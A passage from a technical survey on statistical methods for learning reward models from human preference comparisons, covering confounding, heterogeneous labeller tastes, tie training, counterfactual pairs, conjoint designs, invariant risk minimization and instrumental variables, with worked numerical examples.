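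Another correction is to reweight the comparisons. On technical prompts, each lay person's choice would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each expert's choice 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The weighted rate is again about 57%, but 1,000 comparisons now carry only as much information as about 360 unweighted ones. If lay people wrote 1% of the technical prompts, they would carry as much as about 40. Le and colleagues describe the same weakness in causal preference optimization, which Lin and co-authors proposed in 2024. The method's importance weights make its estimates unbiased but often unstable. A "doubly robust" version adds a model that predicts the outcomes, which steadies the estimates but makes them sensitive to mistakes in that model.

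### Different tastes behind the same choice rates

Random assignment of prompts removes confounding but leaves disagreement. Suppose labellers compare correct answers that differ only in length. In one population, 60% of people give length a weight of 2 and 40% give it a weight of −2. In another, 20% give it a weight of 2 and the remaining 80% don't care. When two answers differ by one unit, the longer one wins at the same rate in both:

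divided population: 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 58%

mostly indifferent population: 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 58%

The rates agree for every other length difference too, because a person with weight 2 and a person with weight −2 together choose the longer answer half the time, as two indifferent people do. Pairwise choices can therefore show at most how many more people hold a taste than hold its exact opposite.

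This depends on people who disagree about length being exact opposites, which they no longer are if everyone also gives correctness a weight of 2. Between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, the correct answer then wins 79% of the time in the divided population and 90% in the mostly indifferent one. So a feature that everyone values can help a developer tell the populations apart, if the developer knows that everyone values it.

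Asking the same person twice also distinguishes the two populations. Two people shown two correct answers of different length disagree 49% of the time in either population. One person asked twice gives different responses 21% of the time in the divided population, where everyone has a firm taste, and 44% of the time in the mostly indifferent one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the gap between the disagreement rate for two people and the rate for one person asked twice measures stable differences between people. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the gap is half the variance of people's average choices.

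If each person judges a pair of answers only once, a 50% choice rate could come from people who all waver, from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference and pick one because they have to. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement is stable, while measuring the share without a preference requires an option to abstain. Their proof assumes that a person's two responses are independent once we know that person's taste. Someone who remembers the first response may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more stable than it is, so it would be wise to leave time between the two.

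### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for whatever affects labellers' choices but is missing from the data, including differences between people. They prove that a standard reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

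This rule gives little weight to how strongly people feel, because someone who desperately needs an answer can contribute no more than a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need. But they are a minority, and preference learning gives their need too little weight.

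*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes how large the error can be. Suppose that 70% of people get 1 unit more reward from answer A than from answer B, and 30% get 3 units less. On average, A is worse by 0.2 units, yet people choose it 53% of the time. If the minority gets 10 units less instead, A is worse by 2.3 units on average, but people still choose it 51% of the time. A standard reward model scores A higher in both cases.

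The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

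If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two share the rest equally, the Borda count ranks answer 2 first. If answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 ranks first, because it beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does. Gopalan and colleagues found the same dependence on sampling in models that cannot express the true reward. When labellers follow different Bradley–Terry models, their pooled choices generally don't follow any single Bradley–Terry model, so the usual reward model has the wrong form even if it is a large neural network.

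Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter, using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136.

### What a third answer reveals

The two populations with different tastes for length can be told apart if each person picks the best of a short, a medium and a long correct answer, each one unit longer than the last.

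| Share choosing each answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Mostly indifferent population | 27% | 29% | 44% |

In the divided population, people who like length pick the long answer and people who dislike length pick the short one, so few pick the medium answer. Indifferent people pick the medium answer a third of the time.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use a 2012 theorem by the econometrician Jeremy Fox and co-authors to reach the general conclusion. If the reward is linear and each person chooses with logistic noise, one choice among three answers from each of an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of weights. The features must vary in every direction, including by small amounts, and very large weights must be rare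 enough. The theorem also assumes there is no confounding, meaning that people's tastes are independent of the prompts and answers they see, so adding a third answer does not replace assigning prompts at random.

A third option is a "necessity", as Chidambaram and colleagues' title puts it, only if each person supplies one comparison and the analyst places no limits on people's tastes. They note that many varied pairs from one person would also reveal that person's weights. But each person's pairs would then have to meet the rank condition, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features.

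The test used simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice from two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then alternated between estimating each person's personality and retraining a language model for each personality. Choosing among three phrases instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached between 71% and 77%. A choice among three phrases also gives more information than a choice between two, so identification may not explain the whole improvement.

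Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask a related question. They want to know how people's valuations of particular items go together, for instance whether those who like one answer tend to like another. In their model, each person's utilities for the items come from a joint normal distribution. The rate at which people choose item i over item j is then

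Φ((average utility of i − average utility of j) / standard deviation of the difference),

where Φ is here the normal distribution function. Each pair reveals only this ratio. If all the averages are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations. In general, three items give three pairwise rates, but the model has four unknowns even after the analyst fixes the arbitrary constant and scale. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more items, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise rates.

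Best-of-three choices supply the missing information. When someone prefers j to k, either j is the best of the three or the order is i, j, k. Therefore

P(order i, j, k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three).

Pairwise and best-of-three rates together give the probability of every ranking of three items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine the averages and correlations up to the same constant and scale. For more items, they put all the estimates on one scale by linking triples that share a pair.

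The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of items. This is manageable for a menu, but in RLHF nearly every answer is a new item, so a developer would have to describe answers by shared features. The gains from using best-of-three choices instead of pairs also vary widely. In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, each model predicted a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others. The model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while models fitted to pairs did no better than chance. On one set of real sushi rankings, the best-of-three model reached 68% and the standard logistic model 66%. On film ratings, the two were almost equally accurate.

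Correlations between tastes matter more when a system offers several options. The logistic model recommended a two-item sushi menu of fatty tuna and tuna. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, a divisive item that appeals to people who care less for tuna. A developer who shows users two candidate answers has a similar reason to learn which tastes go together.

### Estimating the average from anonymous comparisons

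Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the labellers, we cannot in general tell from comparisons which answer has the higher average reward. In the example from Aouad and colleagues, A would also be chosen 53% of the time if everybody preferred it by 0.1.

More structure in the rewards can change this. Suppose rewards are linear and the developer finds two answers that differ in the same way as A and B, but by only a tenth as much. The majority gains 0.1 from the first answer, the minority loses 0.3, and people choose it 49.5% of the time. The logistic curve is almost straight for such small differences, so each person's preference affects this rate in proportion to its strength, and the developer can infer the average preference from the rate. But it takes about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish 49.5% from 50%, and the method works only if everyone's choices are equally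 noisy.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues instead assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The answer that wins more than half the time then also has the higher average utility. Standard training still goes wrong because it fits a single set of weights to the size of each choice rate. When the features are normally distributed, the fitted weights point in the direction of an average that counts each person in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is 0.20 for someone who sees a difference of 1 between typical answers and 0.007 for someone who sees a difference of 5, so the fit almost ignores the person with the stronger view.

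The sign estimator instead selects the reward that correctly predicts the most choices, regardless of how confident the predictions are. With linear rewards, it recovers the direction of the average weights but not their overall size. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

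Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how each simulated person would choose between pairs of chatbot answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. The estimated reward ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the true average reward under standard training, and just under 8% with the sign estimator. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can still help when its symmetry assumption doesn't hold exactly.

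It would still fail in the examples with a small, needy minority, because the majority and the average favour different answers. If rewards are linear, a developer can check for this problem by testing a large and a small version of the same difference between answers. If tastes are symmetric, the same side wins both comparisons. In the example above, A wins 53% of the time but its small version wins only 49.5%, which would show that tastes are skewed.

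In another approach, Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then correct the DPO loss for that variation. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the trained system towards the answers with the highest average reward.

They also consider a developer who can get a label from every type of person on every pair. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, keeping only the unanimous cases and rescaling suitably gives the correct average. In a test with three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But it wastes the data from cases where the types disagree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the language model directly and gives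 the right answer must discard every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the waste but takes more computation.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies require different records, so a developer has to decide what to find out before collecting the data.

| Question | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What would people with one aim choose on other people's prompts? | Recorded aims, each occurring with every kind of prompt | The record covers every confounder |
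| Is disagreement stable? | Repeated labels from one person on the same pair | The second response does not copy the first |
| How do tastes vary? | A choice among three answers from each person, or many varied pairs from each | Tastes don't affect which prompts and answers people see |
| Which valuations go together? | Pairwise and best-of-three choices | Utilities are jointly normal |
| Which answer has the higher average reward? | Anonymous pairs, using the sign estimator | Tastes are symmetric around the average |

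An analyst should address confounding first, because ignoring it may lead them to mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between people, or the reverse. A larger choice set does not prevent this mistake.

Sometimes a developer needs only an average. Pooled comparisons are enough to predict what share of the same population would choose A over B, even if nobody knows who made them. A single system that can't tell its users apart also needs some way to combine their rewards. Shirali and colleagues show that a weighted average is the only kind of combination whose ranking of answers can be determined from the choices. A rule such as helping the worst-off person requires comparing reward levels between people, but each person's reward includes a constant that can't be determined from the choices. Changing one person's constant can change who is worst off, but it shifts the average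 for every answer by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weights as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

A system that adapts to its users needs more than the average weight on length. That average is 0.4 in both populations with different tastes for length, so a system with one style for everybody should treat the two populations alike. A system that can learn each user's taste would write longer answers for 60% of the divided population and shorter ones for the remaining 40%, but most people in the other population would gain nothing from having answers adapted to them.

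## Choosing comparisons that separate the features

When two features always vary together in the data, or the reward model relies on one in place of another, a developer can change which pairs of answers go into training. One simple change is to add ties, which are pairs of answers that have equal true value but differ in a spurious feature. In the running example, a tie could be two correct answers, one 100 words longer than the other.

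### What 1,000 ties add

The information matrix summarises how precisely a set of comparisons determines the weights. Each comparison adds

p(1 − p) × ΔφΔφᵀ,

where p is the probability that the labeller chooses the first answer, and ΔφΔφᵀ is the table of products of the feature differences. Inverting the sum gives the variances of the estimated weights.

Suppose the correct answer is one unit longer in all 10,000 comparisons. Then p(1 − p) is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, and every product is 1. With correctness first, length second and a semicolon between the rows, the matrix is

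10,000 × 0.105 × [1 1; 1 1] = [1050 1050; 1050 1050].

The rows are identical, so the matrix has no inverse and both weights have an infinite standard error. Now replace 1,000 of the comparisons with ties in which one answer is a unit longer. The difference in correctness is zero and labellers choose either answer half the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the matrix becomes

9,000 × 0.105 × [1 1; 1 1] + 1,000 × 0.25 × [0 0; 0 1] = [945 945; 945 1195].

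This matrix does have an inverse. The variance of the length weight is 945 / (945 × 1195 − 945²) = 1/250, which gives a standard error of 0.063. The 250 comes entirely from the ties. The other 9,000 comparisons still determine only the sum of the two weights, but the analyst can now subtract the length weight from that sum, which gives the correctness weight a standard error of 0.071.

Other kinds of pair also break the collinearity. The table shows the standard errors when different pairs replace the same 1,000 comparisons.

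| The 1,000 replacement pairs | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | infinite | infinite |
| Two correct answers, one longer | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| Correct and wrong answers of equal length | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| Short correct answer, long wrong answer | 0.051 | 0.051 |

Pairing short correct answers with long wrong ones works best here, but only because labellers sometimes choose the wrong answer. If the weight on correctness were 4 instead of 2, they would choose the correct answer 98% of the time, and the standard error on the length weight from these pairs would be 0.125. It would still be 0.063 with pairs tied on correctness. Doubling the length gap in the tied pairs would halve their standard error, provided the reward is linear in length.

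### Tie training

These calculations assume that people judge the ties. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose in the same paper as their theorem on persistent spurious weight, doesn't require anyone to choose between tied answers. The developer collects or writes pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, picks each winner with a coin flip, mixes the pairs with ordinary comparisons, and trains with the usual loss.

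Coin flips affect training because confident mistakes dominate the logistic loss. If the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, the loss averages 1.13 over the two outcomes. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore pulls the scores together, which it can do only by reducing the weight on the features that differ between the answers.

Coin flips contain no information about labellers' preferences, so tie training sets the weight on length to zero instead of estimating it from their choices. Suppose labellers do value length, with a weight of 0.5, and length and correctness are collinear in the ordinary comparisons. The analyst can then learn from those comparisons only that the two weights sum to 2.5. If labellers judge the ties, they pick the longer answer 62% of the time, and the analyst recovers weights of 2 on correctness and 0.5 on length. With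 coin flips, the model ends up with weights of 2.5 and 0. It no longer rewards length, but its weight on correctness is 0.5 too high because it includes the labellers' preference for length.

When the ordinary comparisons do contain some evidence about length, ties shrink its weight without removing it. With one causal and one spurious feature and small score differences, Moya and colleagues' equations imply that ties multiply the spurious weight by

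(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + k·t/(1 − t)).

Here t is the share of ties in the training data, ρ is the correlation between the two features in the ordinary comparisons, and k is the average squared difference in the spurious feature among the ties, divided by the same average among the ordinary comparisons. With 10% ties and k = 5, the factor is 0.64 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.25 if their correlation is 0.9, so ties help most when the features are hardest to separate. With several spurious features, the proof needs a further assumption. It rules out badly chosen ties that would make the model rely more on spurious features because those features are correlated with causal ones.

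Ties can't supply a feature that the model lacks. In the earlier model, whose only feature is length, the length weight falls from 0.63 to 0.56 when 10% of the data are ties and to 0.31 when half are, but the model still has no feature for correctness.

In simulations with linear models, the spurious weights fell almost exactly as the theory predicts. The causal weights also moved about 80% of the way towards those of a model that had never seen the spurious features. The results were similar for near-ties, in which the causal features also differed slightly. In the neural network experiment, when a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from its plateau of about 25% to about 70%. In small samples, the ties made little visible difference.

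For the hotel task, Moya and colleagues built ties, which are pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. They randomly chose one hotel in each pair to have the best value of every spurious attribute and gave the other the worst values. For comparison, they built ties in which the slightly better hotel had the better spurious attributes. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

| Training data | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Correlation absent | Correlation reversed |
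|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties whose spurious attributes follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties whose spurious attributes differ sharply at random | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary comparisons, so some of the improvement could reflect the larger dataset. Dataset size can't explain the difference between the two kinds of tie, because there were equal numbers of each. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, raising it from zero to half improved accuracy on reversed pairs by 22 points, and the first 10% of ties accounted for 11 of those points. The model in the last row did better with the correlation reversed than with it absent. A model that ignored the spurious attributes should do equally well on both, so this one may have begun to prefer hotels with worse attributes, unless the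 test sets differ in some other way.

Tie training assumes that the tied answers are equally good. Random errors in these judgments do limited harm, but systematic errors can fix the weights at the wrong values. Suppose hurried labellers judge long wrong answers and short correct ones to be equally good, and the developer uses these pairs as ties. These ties imply that α − λ = 0. Since the ordinary comparisons give α + λ = 2, the model learns weights of 1 and 1, and adding more of these false ties reinforces the error.

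### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties have more effect than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate a tie's influence, which is how much a small extra weight on that tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The influence depends on the score difference m between the tied answers and on whether training on the tie pushes against the model's current reliance once the causal weights have readjusted.

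Computing the influence requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of spurious reliance. The paper also proposes a rule that takes less computation, which is to train a model on ordinary comparisons, score every candidate tie with it and keep the ties with the largest score differences. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the expected influence of a tie with score difference m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). This grows with the size of m, so no other rule that uses only the scores does better on average.

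In linear models, the influence formula correctly predicted 99.8% of the time whether a tie would reduce or increase reliance on spurious features. Choosing ties by score difference also reduced the amount of data needed, since 100 selected ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs as much as about 300 random ones.

The gains carried over to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on 5,000 comparisons plus 500 ties from a pool of 2,000. In a new version of the hotel task, accuracy on reversed pairs was 92.1% with selected ties and 74.6% with random ones. In another task, the safe answer was always preferred to the unsafe one, and the researchers inserted more emojis into the safe answer in most training pairs. Accuracy on reversed pairs was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Using the whole pool of ties lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on emoji pairs like the training ones, because the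 model stopped relying on emoji count, which usually identified the safe answer in those pairs.

Accuracy on reversed pairs can improve simply because the model has learned to penalize emojis. The researchers therefore tested pairs in which emojis were unrelated to safety, and measured the gap between the model's scores for an answer with and without emojis. When they continued training an existing model with ties added, accuracy on the unrelated pairs rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the average squared gap grew from 20.7 to 24.7. Training from scratch on the same ties reduced it to 0.7.

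The selection rule is risky if the pool contains false ties. Suppose a model gives correctness a weight of 1.5 and length a weight of 0.5, and 5% of the supposed ties pair a correct answer with a wrong one of the same length. The two answers' scores differ by 1.5 in a false tie, but by only 0.5 in a genuine tie where the answers differ by one unit of length, so the rule picks every false tie first. Moya and colleagues controlled the ties in their experiments and leave open how to construct reliable ones. Reading the selected ties before training would be an easy precaution.

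### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single chosen feature. If the feature is spurious, the pair is a tie. If it is causal, as when someone inserts an error into a correct answer, the developer knows which version should win, and the pair helps identify the feature's weight.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs in a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Crome labels the better version the winner. It also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question to each pair and labels the pair a tie. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. People don't have to label the new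 pairs or name the spurious features.

Robust reward model training (RRM), which Tianqi Liu and co-authors published in 2025, also uses unrelated questions. It combines a prompt with two answers written for other prompts and labels those answers a tie, without rewriting anything. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models with both methods on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table gives average accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models.

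| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

With the largest base model, Crome beat RRM by 11 points on safety but trailed it by 3 on difficult chat questions. On inputs reworded without changing their meaning, a different kind of reward model, which reads both answers together, scored 60.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome.

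Some of these gains may come from the language model that wrote Crome's edited answers, not from better separation of features. That model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is larger than the reward models, and its edits may have added information about quality that the original comparisons lacked. Crome still beat RRM when the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, but that model is also larger than the reward models. A fairer test would give every method the same number of new pairs from the same language model.

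The main danger is that an edit changes more than the named feature. A language model asked to make an answer less accurate may delete supporting detail, which also shortens the answer. If every such edit removes one unit of length, the feature difference is (1, 1), as in the original comparisons, and the information matrix still has no inverse, however many edits the developer buys. A developer can detect this by measuring length and other likely features before and after editing, then repeating the earlier eigenvalue check on the edited pairs.

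Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with ideal edits, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never alters a spurious one. They acknowledge that real edits can violate this assumption, and they use unrelated questions partly to compensate. For example, if an edit shortens an answer, pairing both versions with an unrelated question should teach the model to ignore the difference in length.

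This works if both answers are equally worthless as replies to the new question. That is plausible for two recipes given in reply to a tax question, but not if one answer contains dangerous instructions, which are bad in reply to anything. Moya and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because answers to different prompts usually differ in causal features too. The pairs are also evidence only that length shouldn't matter when both answers are off topic, and a neural network could learn that while still rewarding length in relevant answers.

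Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that stay on topic, which they made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's causal content while keeping the loser's style. Crome did best on reworded inputs with these ties, and best on RewardBench with ties that used unrelated questions. Both versions beat Crome without ties.

### Randomised features

With ties and edits, the developer or a language model supplies the labels. If nobody knows whether people value a feature, the developer can vary it at random and see which version they choose. Political scientists do this in conjoint experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes the method. Respondents choose between, say, two fictional candidates whose party, gender and education the researcher has drawn at random.

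Random assignment makes the features independent, so no feature predicts another. In the running example, suppose each answer is correct or wrong, and short or one unit longer, with all four combinations equally likely. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard errors are 0.044 for correctness and 0.034 for length.

Researchers often report the average marginal component effect, which is the change in an option's chance of winning when one feature changes, averaged over the other features. They can estimate it by comparing average choice rates, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or additive preferences. They do have to assume that earlier questions don't influence later choices and that the order of the options doesn't affect them.

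The effect also depends on the mix of pairs, so it can't be used in place of a weight. If length has a weight of 0.5, one more unit of length raises an answer's chance of winning by 12 percentage points when both answers are equally correct, but by only 5 when exactly one is correct. A developer who wants to predict choices in deployment should therefore sample the other features in realistic proportions, or fit the weights.

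Molitor and colleagues also provide confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. With ordinary intervals, checking after every batch and stopping once the result looks clear produces too many false findings. In typical designs, the new intervals often reduced the average sample by more than 25%. A developer could use them to stop buying labels once the interval for length is narrow enough.

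The features of a text are harder to randomise than a candidate's party. *From Prompts to Preferences (2026)* presents a platform on which a language model writes the text that respondents see. However, a model told to write a short, correct proof may still leave out steps, so the developer has to check that the answers have their assigned features. Some combinations, such as a complete proof in ten words, may not exist. A literature search found no conjoint study of AI answers that was designed to train a reward model.

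### Using the randomness of language models

A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each answer as an experiment, because chance decided which of several possible answers the user saw. The paper studies outcomes such as engagement, where a user sees only one answer.

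Suppose a chatbot includes facts in 90% of its replies about homework and 10% of its replies about relationships. Users return after 80% of homework replies and 40% of relationship replies, whether or not the replies contain facts. If the two topics are equally common, users return after 76% of factual replies and 44% of the others, so facts seem to help. An analyst who knows how likely each user was to receive a factual reply can compare users with the same probability and find that facts make no difference.

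Athey and colleagues show how to make such a correction without recording what the users are like. The company logs an alternative answer that the user could have seen, along with its probability relative to the answer shown. If the company doesn't have those probabilities, it can sample more answers to the same question and count how many have the feature. The method fails when the feature never varies, for instance if every homework reply contains facts.

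It also does not remove collinearity within answers. The estimate includes the effect of longer answers as the model actually writes them and of everything else that tends to change with length. If the model's longer answers are more often correct, the estimate includes the value of correctness. Athey and colleagues intend this, since a company deciding whether to make its chatbot wordier wants the combined effect, but a reward model needs the separate weights.

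To separate the effects of correctness and length, a developer can sample many answers and select more of the pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. Suppose these make up 5% of pairs. From 20,000 candidate pairs, the developer can keep all 1,000 such pairs and 1,000 of the others, and pay people to judge only those 2,000. The standard error of the length weight is then 0.069, compared with 0.158 for 2,000 pairs chosen at random. The developer must select pairs by their features, before knowing which answer people prefer.

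This approach works best where software can check answers easily, as in some mathematics. It also concentrates the checker's mistakes, so a checker that is wrong on 1% of all pairs is wrong on about 16% of the apparent exceptions.

### Data from several settings

Developers' existing comparisons may come from different sources, such as several labelling companies or language models. If length predicts correctness well in one source and poorly in another, the difference can show that length is a spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization (2019)*, by Arjovsky and colleagues, turned this idea into a training method. Their example is a classifier that recognises cows by the green background. Cows tend to appear with grass in every collection of photographs, but more often in some than in others. The method looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every source.

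If both features are measured accurately, ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data finds the right weights, so the method adds little. It could help with a permanent error. Suppose the checker identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the correct answer is longer in 70% of pairs from one source and 90% from another. The best model for the first source gives length a weight of 0.51, and the best model for the second gives it 1.21. The best model that uses only the checker's verdict gives that verdict a weight of 0.99 for both sources. Requiring the same predictor for both sources therefore leads to the model that ignores length, whereas collecting more comparisons from either source would not.

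The method loses some accuracy on pairs like those in training, because length did help to predict choices there. It fails if the correlation with length is equally strong in every source, because the sources then provide no evidence that length is spurious. It can also discard a causal feature whose effect differs between settings. For example, it may discard detail if experts value it and lay people don't.

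In practice, the training loss includes a penalty that grows when adjusting the final predictor for any one setting alone would improve the fit in that setting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance? (2021)* studies when a few settings are enough to find predictors that work across many, and points out that even an invariant predictor can have a different average loss in each setting. Equal accuracy across settings is therefore a poor test of success. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations (2026)*, a study of text classification, builds training sets with different strengths of spurious correlation because the method relies on differences between settings. A developer could do the same by collecting one batch of answers from a terse language model and another from a wordy one, though a literature search found no use of the method on preference data.

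### Instrumental variables

Philip Wright needed something that shifted the supply of a good without affecting demand. Econometricians call this an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument for length would change how long answers are, be unrelated to unrecorded influences on the choice, and affect the choice only through length. Athey and colleagues mention random assignment to a different algorithm as an instrument, and compare this with changing a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.

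The calculation is simplest with ratings. Suppose a randomly assigned instruction to write more raises length by 0.5 units and ratings by 0.1 on average. The analyst divides the change in ratings by the change in length, which gives an estimated weight on length of 0.2. With choices, the logistic curve makes this ratio unreliable, so the analyst needs a more elaborate model.

Randomising the instruction guarantees that it is unrelated to the labellers' tastes, but not that it affects ratings only through length. A language model told to write more may also reason more carefully. If its answers become correct 5 percentage points more often and the weight on correctness is 2, correctness accounts for the whole increase of 0.1 and the true weight on length is zero. The fewer words the instruction adds, the more a small side effect distorts the ratio.

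*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* proposes instruments as a remedy for reward models that respond to surface features (length, bullet points and a confident tone), and says they would isolate the effect of an answer's quality. That seems too optimistic, because in the paper's own diagram the answer affects the score through its surface features, so an instrument that changes the answer changes those too. Instruments can remove the influence of hidden common causes, but they don't separate the parts of an answer that change together.

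*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes (2022)* gives the conditions for using an instrument when an agent acts over many steps. At each step, the instrument must be independent of the hidden factors and have no direct effect on the current reward or on anything that follows. The method learns from logged rewards rather than comparisons. A literature search found no tests of instrumental variables on preference data, so their use for reward models remains a proposal.

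### Which design to use

The designs differ in what a developer has to know beforehand and in who supplies the labels.

| Design | What the developer must know | Source of labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties with coin-flip labels | Which answers are equally good | Coin flips | Making and checking ties |
| Edits to causal features | Which features should count | The direction of the edit | Rewriting answers and checking the edits |
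| Unrelated questions | That both answers are worthless as replies | Tie labels by rule | Training on many extra pairs |
| Randomised features | Which features to vary | People | Writing answers and paying labellers |
| Selected samples | How to measure the features | People | Sampling and measuring many answers |
| Several settings | Where the spurious correlation differs | Existing choices | Some accuracy on familiar pairs |
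| Instruments | Something that shifts one feature alone | People | Finding a valid instrument |

If the developer can name the spurious feature and change it cleanly, as with emojis, ties are the cheapest choice, though asking people to judge some of them first is still worthwhile. With 400 ties, the standard error of the choice rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to detect a length weight of 0.3. If people consistently prefer the longer answer, the developer has to decide whether length is really spurious.

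When the spurious features are unknown but the causal ones are clear, it makes more sense to edit the causal features and add unrelated questions or on-topic ties to discourage the reward model from relying on anything else. If the causal features are also in doubt, only human choices can help, and the developer should pay for labels on comparisons with randomised features or on selected samples. When new labels are too expensive, data from several settings is worth trying, provided the developer has held back one setting for testing. Instrumental variables are better left to research for now.

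Developers can also combine designs. Suppose a developer has 9,000 comparisons in which correctness and length always move together, and can pay for 1,000 more human labels. Using 400 for ties and 600 to compare short correct answers with long wrong ones would bring the standard errors of both weights below 0.06. The ties would show directly whether people care about length, and the other 600 would show whether they still choose the correct answer when it is shorter.

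## Asking labellers for more than a choice between two

A developer who has to keep the same pairs can still change what labellers record about them. Labellers can explain their choice, judge each answer on its own, or indicate how strongly they prefer one. As with choosing among three answers, this extra information can settle questions that choices between two answers leave open, but using it also requires an assumption about how people report it.

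### Reasons for a choice

When the correct answer is always one unit longer, choices reveal only that the weights on correctness and length, α and λ, sum to 2. Suppose labellers who choose the correct answer also say which feature decided it, and name a feature more often the more it adds to the answer's lead. One version of this rule has the same form as McFadden's logit:

P(labeller names correctness) = σ(α − λ).

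If 88% name correctness, α − λ is 2, so the weights are 2 and 0.

This works only if labellers report honestly. Suppose the true weights on correctness and length are both 1, so half the labellers should name length, but half of those say "correctness" because it sounds better. Then 75% name correctness, and the analyst estimates weights of 1.55 for correctness and 0.45 for length. More labels would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. The rule relating weights to answers is also doubtful. With a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length, it predicts that 12% of labellers name length, even though none of them care about it.

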